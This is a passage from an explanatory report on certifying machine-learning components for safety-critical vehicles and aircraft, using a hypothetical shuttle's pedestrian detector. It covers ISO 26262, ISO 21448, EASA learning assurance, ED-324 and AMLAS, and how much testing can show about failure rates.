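The sums run over all the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 if it isn't. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it only recommends it. Suppose there were three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended, so that the weights add up to 5. If the lack of a specification ruled out one of the highly recommended methods, the score would be 3/5, or 0.6. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs:

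| What the engineers have | Verification | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An interpretable implementation but no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Interpretability matters little for testing, which only requires comparing outputs with the specification, but much more for verification, which requires people to read the component itself. A reviewer who can follow the logic of a pedestrian detector may spot errors in it even without a specification, because people already know how to recognize pedestrians.

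The shuttle's network has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this case, but lacking both cannot leave more methods usable than lacking one, so the scores would be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These scores are weighted counts of methods and don't measure how many errors each method finds, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean half the safety. Salay and Czarnecki judged each method either usable or not and did not list their verdicts, so nobody can recheck the sums. The scores vary little between ASILs, but that doesn't show that other reviewers would have reached the same verdicts. The analysis also used the 2011 edition of the standard, which ISO has since replaced. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites another review by Salay, which found that about 40 per cent of software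 safety methods do not apply to ML. The overall pattern, that testing depends on a specification and review depends on something people can read, is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Traceability and structural coverage

Traceability is meant to reveal missing or unneeded parts, but it cannot do so in a neural network, because any requirement about pedestrians depends on practically all the parameters, and each parameter contributes to practically all the requirements. As Vidot and colleagues point out, training can therefore introduce unintended behaviour that the usual checks neither measure nor prevent. For instance, if most of the pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings, the network might come to rely on the stripes to recognise them.

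Salay and Czarnecki want developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, so that a network doesn't pass for the wrong reason, such as relying on stripes. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. But according to Mohseni and colleagues, designers use such tools mainly to improve their networks, and nobody has shown that the explanations are complete enough to provide traceability.

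Researchers have also proposed replacements for structural coverage. One is neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates. Another adapts modified condition/decision coverage to networks. Salay and Czarnecki think measures like these can serve the original purpose, which seems too optimistic. An engineer can read an unexecuted line of code and work out why the tests missed it, but nobody knows what an inactive neuron is for, so the engineer can't tell what to do about it. High coverage isn't reassuring either, because varied images of empty streets might activate most of the neurons.

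### Conventional requirements have gaps too

Engineers who favour ML can reply that nobody writes complete specifications for conventional systems either. They have good evidence for this. Specification was the largest source of failures in the British study of control-system incidents, and the designs of MCAS and Uber's software had specification gaps.

This reply is correct about whether the requirements are right, but not about whether the component meets them. If a conventional program lacks a rule, engineers can find the omission by reading the code, add the rule in one place and work out what else it affects. If the shuttle's network fails to detect people pushing bicycles, there is no rule to read. Developers can add pictures of such people and retrain, but retraining changes parameters throughout the network and may impair its detection of something else. Even when the requirements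 for conventional software are incomplete, people can check every step from the requirements to the code. They can't do this with a network, so the many failures that faulty specifications cause in readable software are hardly a reason to worry less about networks.

### Starting from the whole vehicle

Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the complete specification with the strongest partial specification that engineers can write and requirements for the data. Both should follow from a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, which engineers can still state in physical terms. For example, the shuttle must stop before it reaches any pedestrian who is in or might walk into its path.

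If the shuttle travels at 20 kilometres an hour, starts braking half a second after a report and slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 8 metres and 2.4 seconds to stop. An adult walking briskly covers about 3.5 metres in that time. The network must therefore report anyone within 3.5 metres of the shuttle's path by the time the shuttle is 8 metres away.

This calculation involves choices about whom to protect. A running child can cover more than 9 metres in 2.4 seconds, so the engineers have to widen the strip or slow the shuttle near schools. If someone steps out from behind a van 4 metres ahead, no detector can help at full speed, and the shuttle can protect that person only by passing parked vans slowly.

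Salay and Czarnecki recommend that, before developing a network, engineers check whether conventional programming can meet the requirement and, if so, use it. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" would pass this check, because lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing can find solid objects without identifying them. A shuttle with this equipment could stop for a pedestrian directly in its path without a network. It would still need to recognise people at the roadside, because a shuttle that stopped for every lamp post within 3.5 metres of its path would be unusable.

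### Defining the operating conditions

The engineers next state the conditions in which the network has to meet this requirement. EASA asks for two such descriptions. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes those for the ML component in finer detail. (The car industry uses "ODD" for the whole vehicle.)

EASA doesn't prescribe a method for writing either. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). In their method, developers first describe the system's users and typical scenarios. They then list the conditions in a table, grouped into fixed scenery, environment and moving objects, and mark each as included or excluded. Next they break the system into functions and identify those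 that use ML. For each of these, they go through the table line by line, keep the conditions that matter, and add details such as sensor errors. The resulting table for the ML component has two extra columns, for the expected distribution of each value and the sensor that supplies it.

Werner and colleagues applied this method to an experimental collision avoidance system for aircraft. The system covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the component that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the difference in height between two aircraft. Its ODD therefore lists a range of −10,000 to 10,000 feet for that difference and omits altitude. They judged that the method fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they had selected and partly met the other three.

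A simplified table for the shuttle, with invented values, might look like this:

| Condition | Whole shuttle | Network | Source of the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Up to 20 km/h | Up to 20 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Light | Daylight, or night on lit streets | At least 5 lux on the road | Light sensor |
| Weather | No snow or fog | Rain up to 4 mm an hour | Rain sensor |
| Distance to the pedestrian | Not listed | 1 to 30 metres | Labels in the data |
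| Visible part of the pedestrian | Not listed | At least half the body | Labels in the data |

The table can mislead developers in several ways. For example, it doesn't list the position of the sun. In this format, developers assume that an unlisted condition has no effect, and Werner and colleagues say that developers must validate this assumption. Otherwise, a low sun may blind the shuttle's cameras while every value in the table is within range.

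Listing each condition separately also allows every combination of the listed values. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format can't express a rule such as "rain only in daylight". Their example also assumes, unrealistically but in line with earlier research, that pilots react in zero seconds and that GPS has no error.

The last row of the shuttle's table is the most dangerous, because it removes from the requirement a hard case that the shuttle will still meet on the street. The shuttle can stay in the depot when it snows, but it can't avoid encountering a child who is three-quarters hidden by a parked car. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate, because someone or something, by default the vehicle itself, must also prevent operation outside them. An ODD should therefore exclude only conditions that the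 shuttle can recognise and avoid. The engineers should delete the row about visibility and accept the harder task.

Developers can also derive an ODD from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed and light. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each of the N points, equal to 1 at the point itself and falling towards 0 with distance, and combine them:

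α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A new condition x counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-back records to set the threshold so that it would wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10 per cent. If developers know of conditions outside the ODD, the method narrows the bells near them. This approach would solve the problem of combinations for the shuttle. If the shuttle had driven in rain only by day and at night only in dry weather, a rainy night would lie far from every recorded point and fall outside the ODD.

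Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they knew the true ODD. Over 99 per cent of the test conditions that it accepted were inside the ODD. But at the 10 per cent setting it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid test conditions for vertical manoeuvres and 46 per cent for horizontal ones, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD. For a safety argument, rejecting valid conditions is better than accepting invalid ones. In another test they removed a region from the vertical data. The simplest alternative, drawing the tightest convex boundary round the remaining records, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the points in that region. The new method accepted 4 per cent, and about half a per cent once it used those points as known exclusions.

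The weakness of this approach is that it identifies where the data are dense, not where operation is safe, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. If the shuttle had driven into the setting sun on a hundred evenings with nobody in its way, its ODD would include low sun.

### Setting a performance requirement

Within the ODD, the network may miss one encounter in 10⁸. This rate means something different from a relay's failure rate. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same images, so the randomness comes from which encounters the shuttle happens to have. The requirement must therefore state the expected mix of encounters, because the same network might meet its target in a business park but fail to meet it outside a school.

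Developers must also write the requirement per encounter instead of per image. At 20 images a second, the cameras take about 80 images while the shuttle approaches a pedestrian from 30 metres to 8. If the network had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the pedestrian in each image, it would almost never miss them in all 80. But the misses are not independent, because a dark coat that makes a child hard to detect is present in every image. Developers therefore can't calculate the miss rate per encounter from the accuracy per image.

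The engineers also need to limit false alarms, because a network that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one. The shuttle's requirement might allow one false stop in 50 hours.

Even a correct average can hide a group of people at much greater risk. Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a wheelchair user, and the network misses five in a million of those encounters and four in a billion of all others. The overall miss rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, which meets the target. Yet the network is 1,250 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else in a given encounter, and more than half of all misses involve wheelchair users.

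Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in safety-critical systems. They propose that developers specify how common each condition is and set a separate target for each. In their invented example, the model must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians on fine days but only 85 per cent on rainy nights, when vehicles are more numerous and take priority. A lower target would be wrong for the shuttle because it would put the few people who walk on rainy nights at greater risk. It would be better to require each listed group and condition to meet 10⁻⁸ separately, although this would still protect only the groups that somebody thought to list.

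Setting any error rate for software departs from ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki explain that engineers accept a small failure rate for hardware because they can't eliminate random failures, but they can eliminate any software error on a known input. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore still have developers carefully assess each test that an ML component fails. This is a heavy burden, because networks usually get some of their test images wrong.

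### Partial specifications

A partial specification is a rule that every input and output must obey, although it does not fully determine the output. One useful type is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output unchanged. If F is the network, I an image and g the change, then:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

For the shuttle, g might darken the image by 10 per cent or add light rain. Other changes should alter the output predictably. If g mirrors the image, for instance, the boxes round the pedestrians should move to their mirrored positions. The general form is F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), where g′ is the matching change to the output.

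Engineers can also set bounds on outputs, such as requiring that no reported pedestrian be taller than 2.4 metres or move more than half a metre between two images taken a twentieth of a second apart. Developers can use such rules to create extra training images, guide training, write tests and check outputs in operation, and can sometimes prove that a network obeys them. Because a rule applies to every image of a given kind, it covers some cases that a finite data set leaves out.

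These rules require only consistent answers, so a network can obey all of them and still fail to find pedestrians. A network that never reported anybody would satisfy every rule, because its empty output would not change when the image darkened and would contain nobody who was too tall or too fast.

Some rules also have exceptions. A tall parent with a child on their shoulders can exceed 2.4 metres. Salay and Czarnecki suggest the rule that a pedestrian can't be in a shop window, because a figure there may be a mannequin, but someone behind a glass door may be about to walk out. The shuttle may safely use such rules to become more cautious, for example by slowing down when an output looks implausible, but it should never use them to discard a report. Invariants also need limits, because a dark enough image no longer shows the pedestrian.

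### Requirements for the data

The data have to convey whatever the rules leave out, so engineers specify the data too. Salay and Czarnecki want the data set to cover the whole range of inputs and to contain more examples where the risk is higher. According to Kuwajima and colleagues, test data should reflect real operation and can serve as the requirement itself, while training data are a design choice that helps the network meet it.

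This distinction matters for rare cases. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying in the road, a representative sample of a million encounters contains only about 100 such encounters. The shuttle's developers should therefore collect many more for training. They also need extra ones for testing, and should report the results on these cases separately and weight them by their true frequency when calculating the overall rate.

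The number of combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes, such as light, rain, clothing and posture, with three values each, give 59,049 combinations. Requiring only that every pair of values occur together leaves 405 pairs to cover, but a dangerous combination of three conditions may then be missing. Developers can borrow other methods from conventional testing, such as collecting images at the edges of the ODD, here at exactly 5 lux. They can also consult catalogues of known difficulties, such as CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,469 entries for computer vision that Kuwajima and colleagues describe.

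The labels can be wrong in a more basic way, because labellers must decide what counts as a pedestrian. They might disagree about someone pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was, or about a person on a scooter, a reflection or a life-size poster. The instructions that settle such cases define "pedestrian" in practice, so safety engineers should review them as requirements. If the instructions exclude anyone who is less than half visible, the network will learn to ignore those people. Failing to detect them will then count as correct on the test set, so no score based on those labels can reveal the mistake.

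### Conditions that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 addresses problems like the low sun missing from the shuttle's table. In the standard, a "triggering condition" is a circumstance that turns a weakness in a system, either an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation, into hazardous behaviour. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 is known and safe, area 2 known and hazardous, area 3 unknown and hazardous, and area 4 unknown and safe. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk, so a small area 3 may still contain most of the risk.

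Engineers first decide how much residual risk is acceptable, then search systematically for weaknesses and triggering conditions. The standard illustrates one method, systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways a control action could be unsafe. For the shuttle, engineers would start from "the brakes are not applied although a person is in the way" and work back to possible causes, such as glare, a dirty lens or a late report. They then change the design or restrict the system's use, and test the known scenarios.

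*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that conditions in a scenario are often related, and that engineers must account for this when they estimate its risk. Suppose it rains during 10 per cent of encounters and 5 per cent of pedestrians carry open umbrellas, which can hide their heads. Multiplying the figures gives 0.5 per cent for encounters with both. But people open umbrellas because it is raining, so the true figure is close to 5 per cent.

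Automated searches can move scenarios out of area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that creates layouts in a simulator and runs a navigation system through them. When the system violates a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as an area 3 scenario. Engineers can then reclassify it as a known scenario in area 2 and develop a countermeasure to bring it into area 1. But a simulator can only produce conditions that somebody built into it, so if nobody modelled glare, no number of layouts will reveal that low sun blinds the cameras.

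ISO 21448 requires statistical evidence that the risk from scenarios that remain unknown is low enough. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires monitoring after release, including checking how accurate the original estimate was. For the shuttle, a single allowance of dangerous misses covers both known and unknown conditions. No list of conditions, however long, can show that the network stays within that allowance. Showing this takes a very large number of encounters, so that unlisted conditions have a chance to occur.

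## Controlling data, training and verification

Standards for conventional software accept evidence of careful development in place of a measured failure rate. EASA has proposed an equivalent for ML components called learning assurance, which consists of planned activities on data, training and verification that justify confidence in the trained component. EASA wants these activities to show that the component does its job well enough, generalises to new inputs, and is robust (still works in adverse conditions).

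Learning assurance replaces only part of conventional development. System engineers still derive requirements from the whole vehicle or aircraft and test the finished system against them. Programmers still follow DO-178C when they develop the code that runs the network. Between requirements and testing, training replaces design and coding by people.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA draws the development of an ML component as a W because the process goes down and up twice. The team first prepares data, trains a model and tests it, then converts the trained model to run on the target hardware and tests it again. Teams often repeat steps, so the W shows how the steps depend on one another more than the order in which people do them.

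The steps in this table are EASA's, while the questions and defects are illustrations for the shuttle:

| Step | What the team produces | What an assessor might ask | A typical defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Requirements for the network, its ODD and its data | Did experts on both the vehicle and the network review them? | The team shrinks the images to save time and never tells the safety engineers |
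| Data management | Training, validation and test sets, with a record of every change | Could anything in the test set have influenced training? | Neighbouring images from one video are in both the training and test sets |
| Training | Training settings, training curves and a trained model | If the team trained the network again, would it perform as well? | Training favours distant pedestrians over near ones |
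| Verification of the trained model | Test results, including results in adverse conditions | How many other models did the team try on this test set? | The team picks whichever model scores best on the test set |
| Implementation | A version that runs on the shuttle's computer, and a list of conversions | Which conversions could change an answer? | Rounding makes the network ignore faint figures |
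| Verification of the implemented model | Test results from the shuttle's computer and cameras | Did the team use the same hardware as the vehicle? | Reports are correct but arrive too late |
| Verification of data and learning | Confirmation that all the checks are complete | Do the tests cover the final ODD? | The team extended the ODD after the tests |

### Requirements and data

The team first writes a plan for meeting each of EASA's objectives. It then records the component's requirements, including some that conventional software rarely needs. For example, the component must support monitoring of whether it is inside its ODD, and it must detect inputs unlike those it was developed for.

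Later steps produce derived requirements, which are new requirements that cannot be traced to the original ones. Suppose the shuttle's computer is too slow for full camera images, so the team shrinks them to a third of their height and width. A distant child who was 73 pixels tall is now 24. Software decisions like this one affect safety, so EASA requires developers to pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

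To check whether the data are complete, the team can divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. For the shuttle, four ranges of speed, five of light, four of rain and six of distance would give 480 boxes. A million images would put about 2,000 in each box on average, but some boxes might still be empty, such as one for high speed on a dark, wet night. The method only covers conditions that somebody has listed, and EASA accepts that nobody could list every background an image might contain. EASA also reports that MLEAP, an EU research project on approving ML, found that engineers must assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

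A complete data set can still have the wrong proportions. For single quantities such as brightness, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the distribution expected in service. For whole images, EASA describes a discriminator, a function that estimates how likely a data set is to have come from the ODD. The discriminator needs no labels, so it is easy to check that it gives high values for data from the ODD and low values for other data, as it should. However, a discriminator that is a trained network needs evidence of its own.

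People or software may label the data. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA proposed that an AI tool may not need qualification (evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a labelling program would need qualification if people checked only a sample of its labels, but not if they checked all of them.

Cleaning the data can introduce errors too. A script that deletes blurred or very dark images as faulty might remove most of the images taken on rainy nights. EASA lists removing supposed outliers as a source of error, and requires each operation on the data to be reproducible so that the team can trace a data set back to its source. The team must also keep the data sets and the tools that process them under version control, like source code.

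According to EASA, the test set in safety-related applications should have no data point in common with the sets the team uses during training. A team can follow this rule and still defeat its purpose, because neighbouring images recorded at 20 a second are almost identical. If the team assigns 70 per cent of the images to training at random, about 91 per cent of the test images will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The test will then partly measure how well the network has memorised its training images. To avoid this, the team should assign each journey to a single set, and preferably keep some streets entirely for testing.

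### Training

Before training starts, the team records the network's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and the loss function, which calculates the number that training reduces. EASA wants developers to explain how the loss relates to the performance they need. The shuttle's loss could easily fall without the shuttle becoming safer. For example, if the loss counts every pedestrian equally and nine in ten are more than 15 metres away, training may improve the detection of distant people but worsen the detection of those closest to the shuttle, who are in the most danger.

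The team also has to choose how complex the model should be. A model that is too simple makes errors even on its training data, a problem known as high bias. A model that is too complex has high variance, meaning it learns the peculiarities of its training images, so training on different images would have produced a noticeably different model. To estimate variance, the team can divide the data into five parts, train five times with a different part left out each time, and compare the results.

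EASA requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. Training usually starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Suppose five runs produce networks that miss 8, 9, 8, 10 and 31 encounters in the validation set. The fifth run matters even if the team uses one of the networks with 8 misses, because it shows that the process sometimes produces a much worse network for an unknown reason. The same cause may have left less visible defects in the other networks.

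EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on its training data, although it acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. For now, it does not accept applications in which the component keeps learning during operation.

Many teams start from a network that somebody else has trained. EASA expects them to assess whether the network's purpose, operating conditions, performance and documentation suit the new use. They may rely on the supplier's documentation to show that the training met EASA's objectives, but if that documentation is insufficient, they have to meet the objectives themselves. This will be hard with a free network from the internet if its publisher kept no record of the data.

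EASA also wants unused functions deactivated. In a conventional program, developers can remove a function or make it unreachable. If a network recognises 80 kinds of object and the shuttle needs to detect only pedestrians, the team can suppress the other 79 outputs. But the parameters that produce those outputs also affect how the network detects pedestrians.

### Verification of the trained model

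The team next runs the trained model on the test set and checks it against each requirement. It adds small disturbances, such as sensor noise, to see whether the output remains stable throughout the ODD. It also tests the model on difficult weather, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead it. Developers can add the adversarial inputs to the training data and retrain the model to make it more robust.

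Each such return to training makes the test set less trustworthy. EASA warns that if the team changes the data or settings because of a test result, it may need a new, independent test set. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which would miss one encounter in 10,000 in service, and tests them all on the same 100,000 encounters. Each network will miss 10 on average, but the best of the 20 will typically miss only about 5, by luck. If the team reports that result, the network will look about twice as good as it is. An assessor therefore needs a record, kept from the start, of every model the team tried on the test set, including those it abandoned.

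### Implementation on the target hardware

Teams usually train a network on powerful computers and then run it on a smaller computer in the vehicle. They freeze the parameters, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the rest into a form the smaller computer can run.

Some ways of making a model smaller also change its answers. Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little, and quantisation stores parameters with less precision. EASA treats changes that affect behaviour as part of the learning process, so that verification of the trained model covers them. It still allows a team to choose fixed-point arithmetic during implementation, which can also introduce rounding, as long as the team confirms that the model's behaviour stays within the expected tolerances.

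Comparing overall scores isn't enough to confirm that a converted network behaves like the original. Suppose each network misses 10 of the 100,000 test encounters, but 4 of the converted network's misses are encounters the original didn't miss. The scores are the same, so the team will only find the four new misses by comparing the two networks case by case.

Existing aviation guidance covers most of the software and hardware work at this stage. EASA identifies graphics processors, the chips on which many networks run, as an exception, because the guidance does not account for the complex ways their parts can interfere with one another or for how their timing can vary. If a report arrives half a second late, the shuttle needs almost 3 more metres to stop.

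EASA expects the team to test the component both on its target computer and within its subsystem, connected to the sensors. Testing with the sensors connected can reveal faults that testing on stored images cannot, such as a camera that adapts too slowly when the shuttle leaves a tunnel.

### Verification of verification

EASA calls its last ML-specific step "verification of verification". Reviewers confirm that the data, the trained model and the implemented component have been through all the required checks. They examine whether the tests covered the whole ODD and every pair of ODD parameters, and whether the ODD itself is still appropriate. They can start before the implemented model has passed its tests, but can finish only afterward. Quality assurance staff, with whatever independence the project requires, also check that the team followed its plan or dealt with any deviations.

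These controls are good at finding work the team left out. But the data, tests and coverage checks are all based on the ODD, so they are unlikely to reveal a condition missing from it, such as low sun.

### The documents and their legal standing

EASA described this process in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper and then drafted rules on AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. A joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing an industry standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The committee outlined the standard for the FAA in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Outside aviation, the main documents are ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC TR 5469 for functional safety in general, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York.

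| Document | Legal standing | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, which EASA may apply to individual projects | AI Levels 1 and 2; no learning in operation; no supervised learning at DAL A or B |
| NPA 2025-07 | A proposal, not yet in force | Limited criticality at first; no learning in operation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A draft industry standard | Supervised learning before deployment; nothing above DAL C; no information security or human factors |
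| ISO/PAS 8800 | A voluntary specification | Road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A technical report without binding requirements | Describes methods and risks; sets no pass mark |
| AMLAS | Published guidance with no official status | Supervised learning before deployment; the ML component, not the whole system |

EASA can refer to the Concept Paper in a certification review item, which records how a project will deal with a new issue, so the paper can affect an applicant even though it is not a regulation. Regulators can also write a special condition, an extra requirement for a product that existing rules do not adequately cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework and finds that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover these systems.

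NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposal for bringing the AI Act's requirements into aviation, is drafted as a set of detailed specifications. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. Organisations could introduce a retrained model only through a controlled and documented change.

When the consultation opened, Unmanned Airspace reported that the second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. According to Ryan, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. Meanwhile, the proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge.

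ED-324 is also late. Its committee, founded in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and planned to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. After publication, regulators would still have to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, as they did DO-178C.

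The standard applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. Engineers assess the constituent as a single unit. This is sensible because a mistake in the code that crops a model's images can cause a failure as easily as the model's own parameters can. The required objectives depend on how a failure would affect safety. An applicant can't use the standard if the hazard analysis shows that the constituent needs more than DAL C.

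This limit would exclude the shuttle's network if aviation rules applied to it. A missed pedestrian could kill someone outside the vehicle, which the FAA would class as hazardous, and hazardous failures require DAL B. EASA's Concept Paper would exclude the network for the same reason. The most detailed processes for ML therefore do not cover the functions for which this kind of evidence matters most. SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit as a way to contain the risk of a new technology.

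Road vehicle engineers face no such limit. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data through its own life cycle, build an argument that the component is safe enough, and keep monitoring it after release. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it is provisional, and ISO must periodically review it and eventually replace or withdraw it. The shuttle's developers could follow it at ASIL D, but it supplies no method known to achieve ASIL D for a pedestrian detector.

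In other industries, engineers start from IEC 61508. The 2010 edition of its software part rates AI as a technique for fault correction, in which software predicts or corrects faults in a running system. It recommends against this technique at SIL 2, 3 and 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry doesn't cover a network that detects pedestrians, since that network isn't correcting faults, though people sometimes read it as a ban on ML in safety functions. Developers can still use a technique that the standard recommends against if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

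ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is more useful here. It sorts applications by how the AI is used, from a component that makes automatic decisions in a safety function to one that is fully separated from the safety function. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. For Class III, the known methods are not enough to do so.

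The shuttle's network makes automatic decisions in a safety function, and it is clearly not Class I. It belongs in Class II if data management, testing and the other methods can together make up for the missing specification. The classification clarifies this question but does not resolve it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor to the report, TS 22440, to turn its ideas into requirements. The work is shared between the committee on AI and the committee behind IEC 61508, which has also been preparing a third edition of that standard.

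AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021, takes the form of a safety case. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The stages resemble EASA's steps, but in each one the team also writes part of an argument, giving a claim, such as "the test data are independent", the evidence for it, and the reasons why the evidence supports it. A team that splits its videos at random could meet a checklist requirement for separate data sets, but it would struggle to argue convincingly that the sets are independent.

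### What engineers have carried through in practice

A research project on an airborne runway sign classifier shows how far existing standards can apply to machine learning. The classifier uses a deep neural network to find and read airport signs in camera images. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel first argued in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021) that a low-criticality ML system could meet every objective of the current standards if its developers accepted certain assumptions about how they train it.

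They could make this argument because, at DAL D, DO-178C doesn't require low-level requirements, traceability from them to the code, or structural coverage. A network can't supply these in any useful form, so the project avoided the hardest problems by staying at that level. DAL D is appropriate only if misreading a sign has minor consequences.

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues then developed the classifier to DAL C. They used two dissimilar networks and additional data management methods, rather than showing that a single network could meet the stricter objectives. They relied on an established aviation rule that independent components developed to a lower level can sometimes support a function at a higher one.

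The weak point is the independence of the two networks, since both may miss signs that were rare or wrongly labelled in their training images. EASA does not allow reduced assurance levels inside an ML component, so an applicant who put both networks in one component could not use this route with EASA. The project is a worked example of the paperwork and the design, and no authority has approved a product based on it.

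Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for road vehicles that detects pedestrians with a neural network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete safety case for the network, which they released for others to reuse. SMIRK resembles the shuttle more closely than a sign reader does, but it ran only in a simulator and within a deliberately minimal ODD. The example shows that a team can write the whole argument, but not whether the argument would hold on a real street.

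EASA's Concept Paper includes examples from industry, such as a visual landing system developed with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing. EASA says the developers applied its guidance partially in these cases. Together, the examples show that engineers can carry out the individual steps, but complete attempts have so far been limited to low-criticality systems, redundant designs or simulation.

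### Does following the process make failures rare?

The main objection to learning assurance is that no study links these activities to a known failure rate. Nobody has shown that networks developed with independent test sets and reproducible training fail a tenth as often in service as those developed without them. A team could complete every step and still not know whether its network misses one pedestrian in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

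Defenders of the process can reply that following conventional standards such as DO-178C does not prove a failure rate either, so it would be inconsistent to demand such proof from learning assurance alone.

The reply is right about the numbers, but it leaves out two advantages of conventional software: a long service record and rules that reviewers can read. Learning assurance has no comparable record. Reviewers of a network can check how the team collected the data and ran the training, but they cannot check what the network learned.

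Starting at low criticality is reasonable, because operators can gain experience where a failure does limited damage. Justifying the move to higher levels this way would take a long time, since a good record at DAL C is weak evidence that the same process can deliver the far lower failure rates expected at DAL A or B. There is also pressure to move faster. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that ML can help with tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. For such tasks, rejecting ML may mean doing without the function or leaving it to a person.

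One advantage of learning assurance over the conventional process is that it measures performance directly. SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in ML as meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error, so a deployed model that gives some wrong answers is still "correct" if its errors stay within the threshold. The other steps make the measurement more trustworthy by keeping the test data separate, recording discarded models and repeating the tests on the real hardware. But these steps don't establish the error rate, so the shuttle's developers can't claim one dangerous miss in a hundred million encounters merely because they followed the process.

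## How much testing can show

The direct way to find out how often the shuttle's network misses pedestrians is to freeze the network, take it through a large number of encounters and count the dangerous misses. But a test large enough to confirm a target of one miss in a hundred million encounters would be hard to carry out.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose the network misses the pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. It gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad network could pass by luck, so the developers choose a confidence level C and make the test long enough that a network with miss rate p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

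(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of encounters:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

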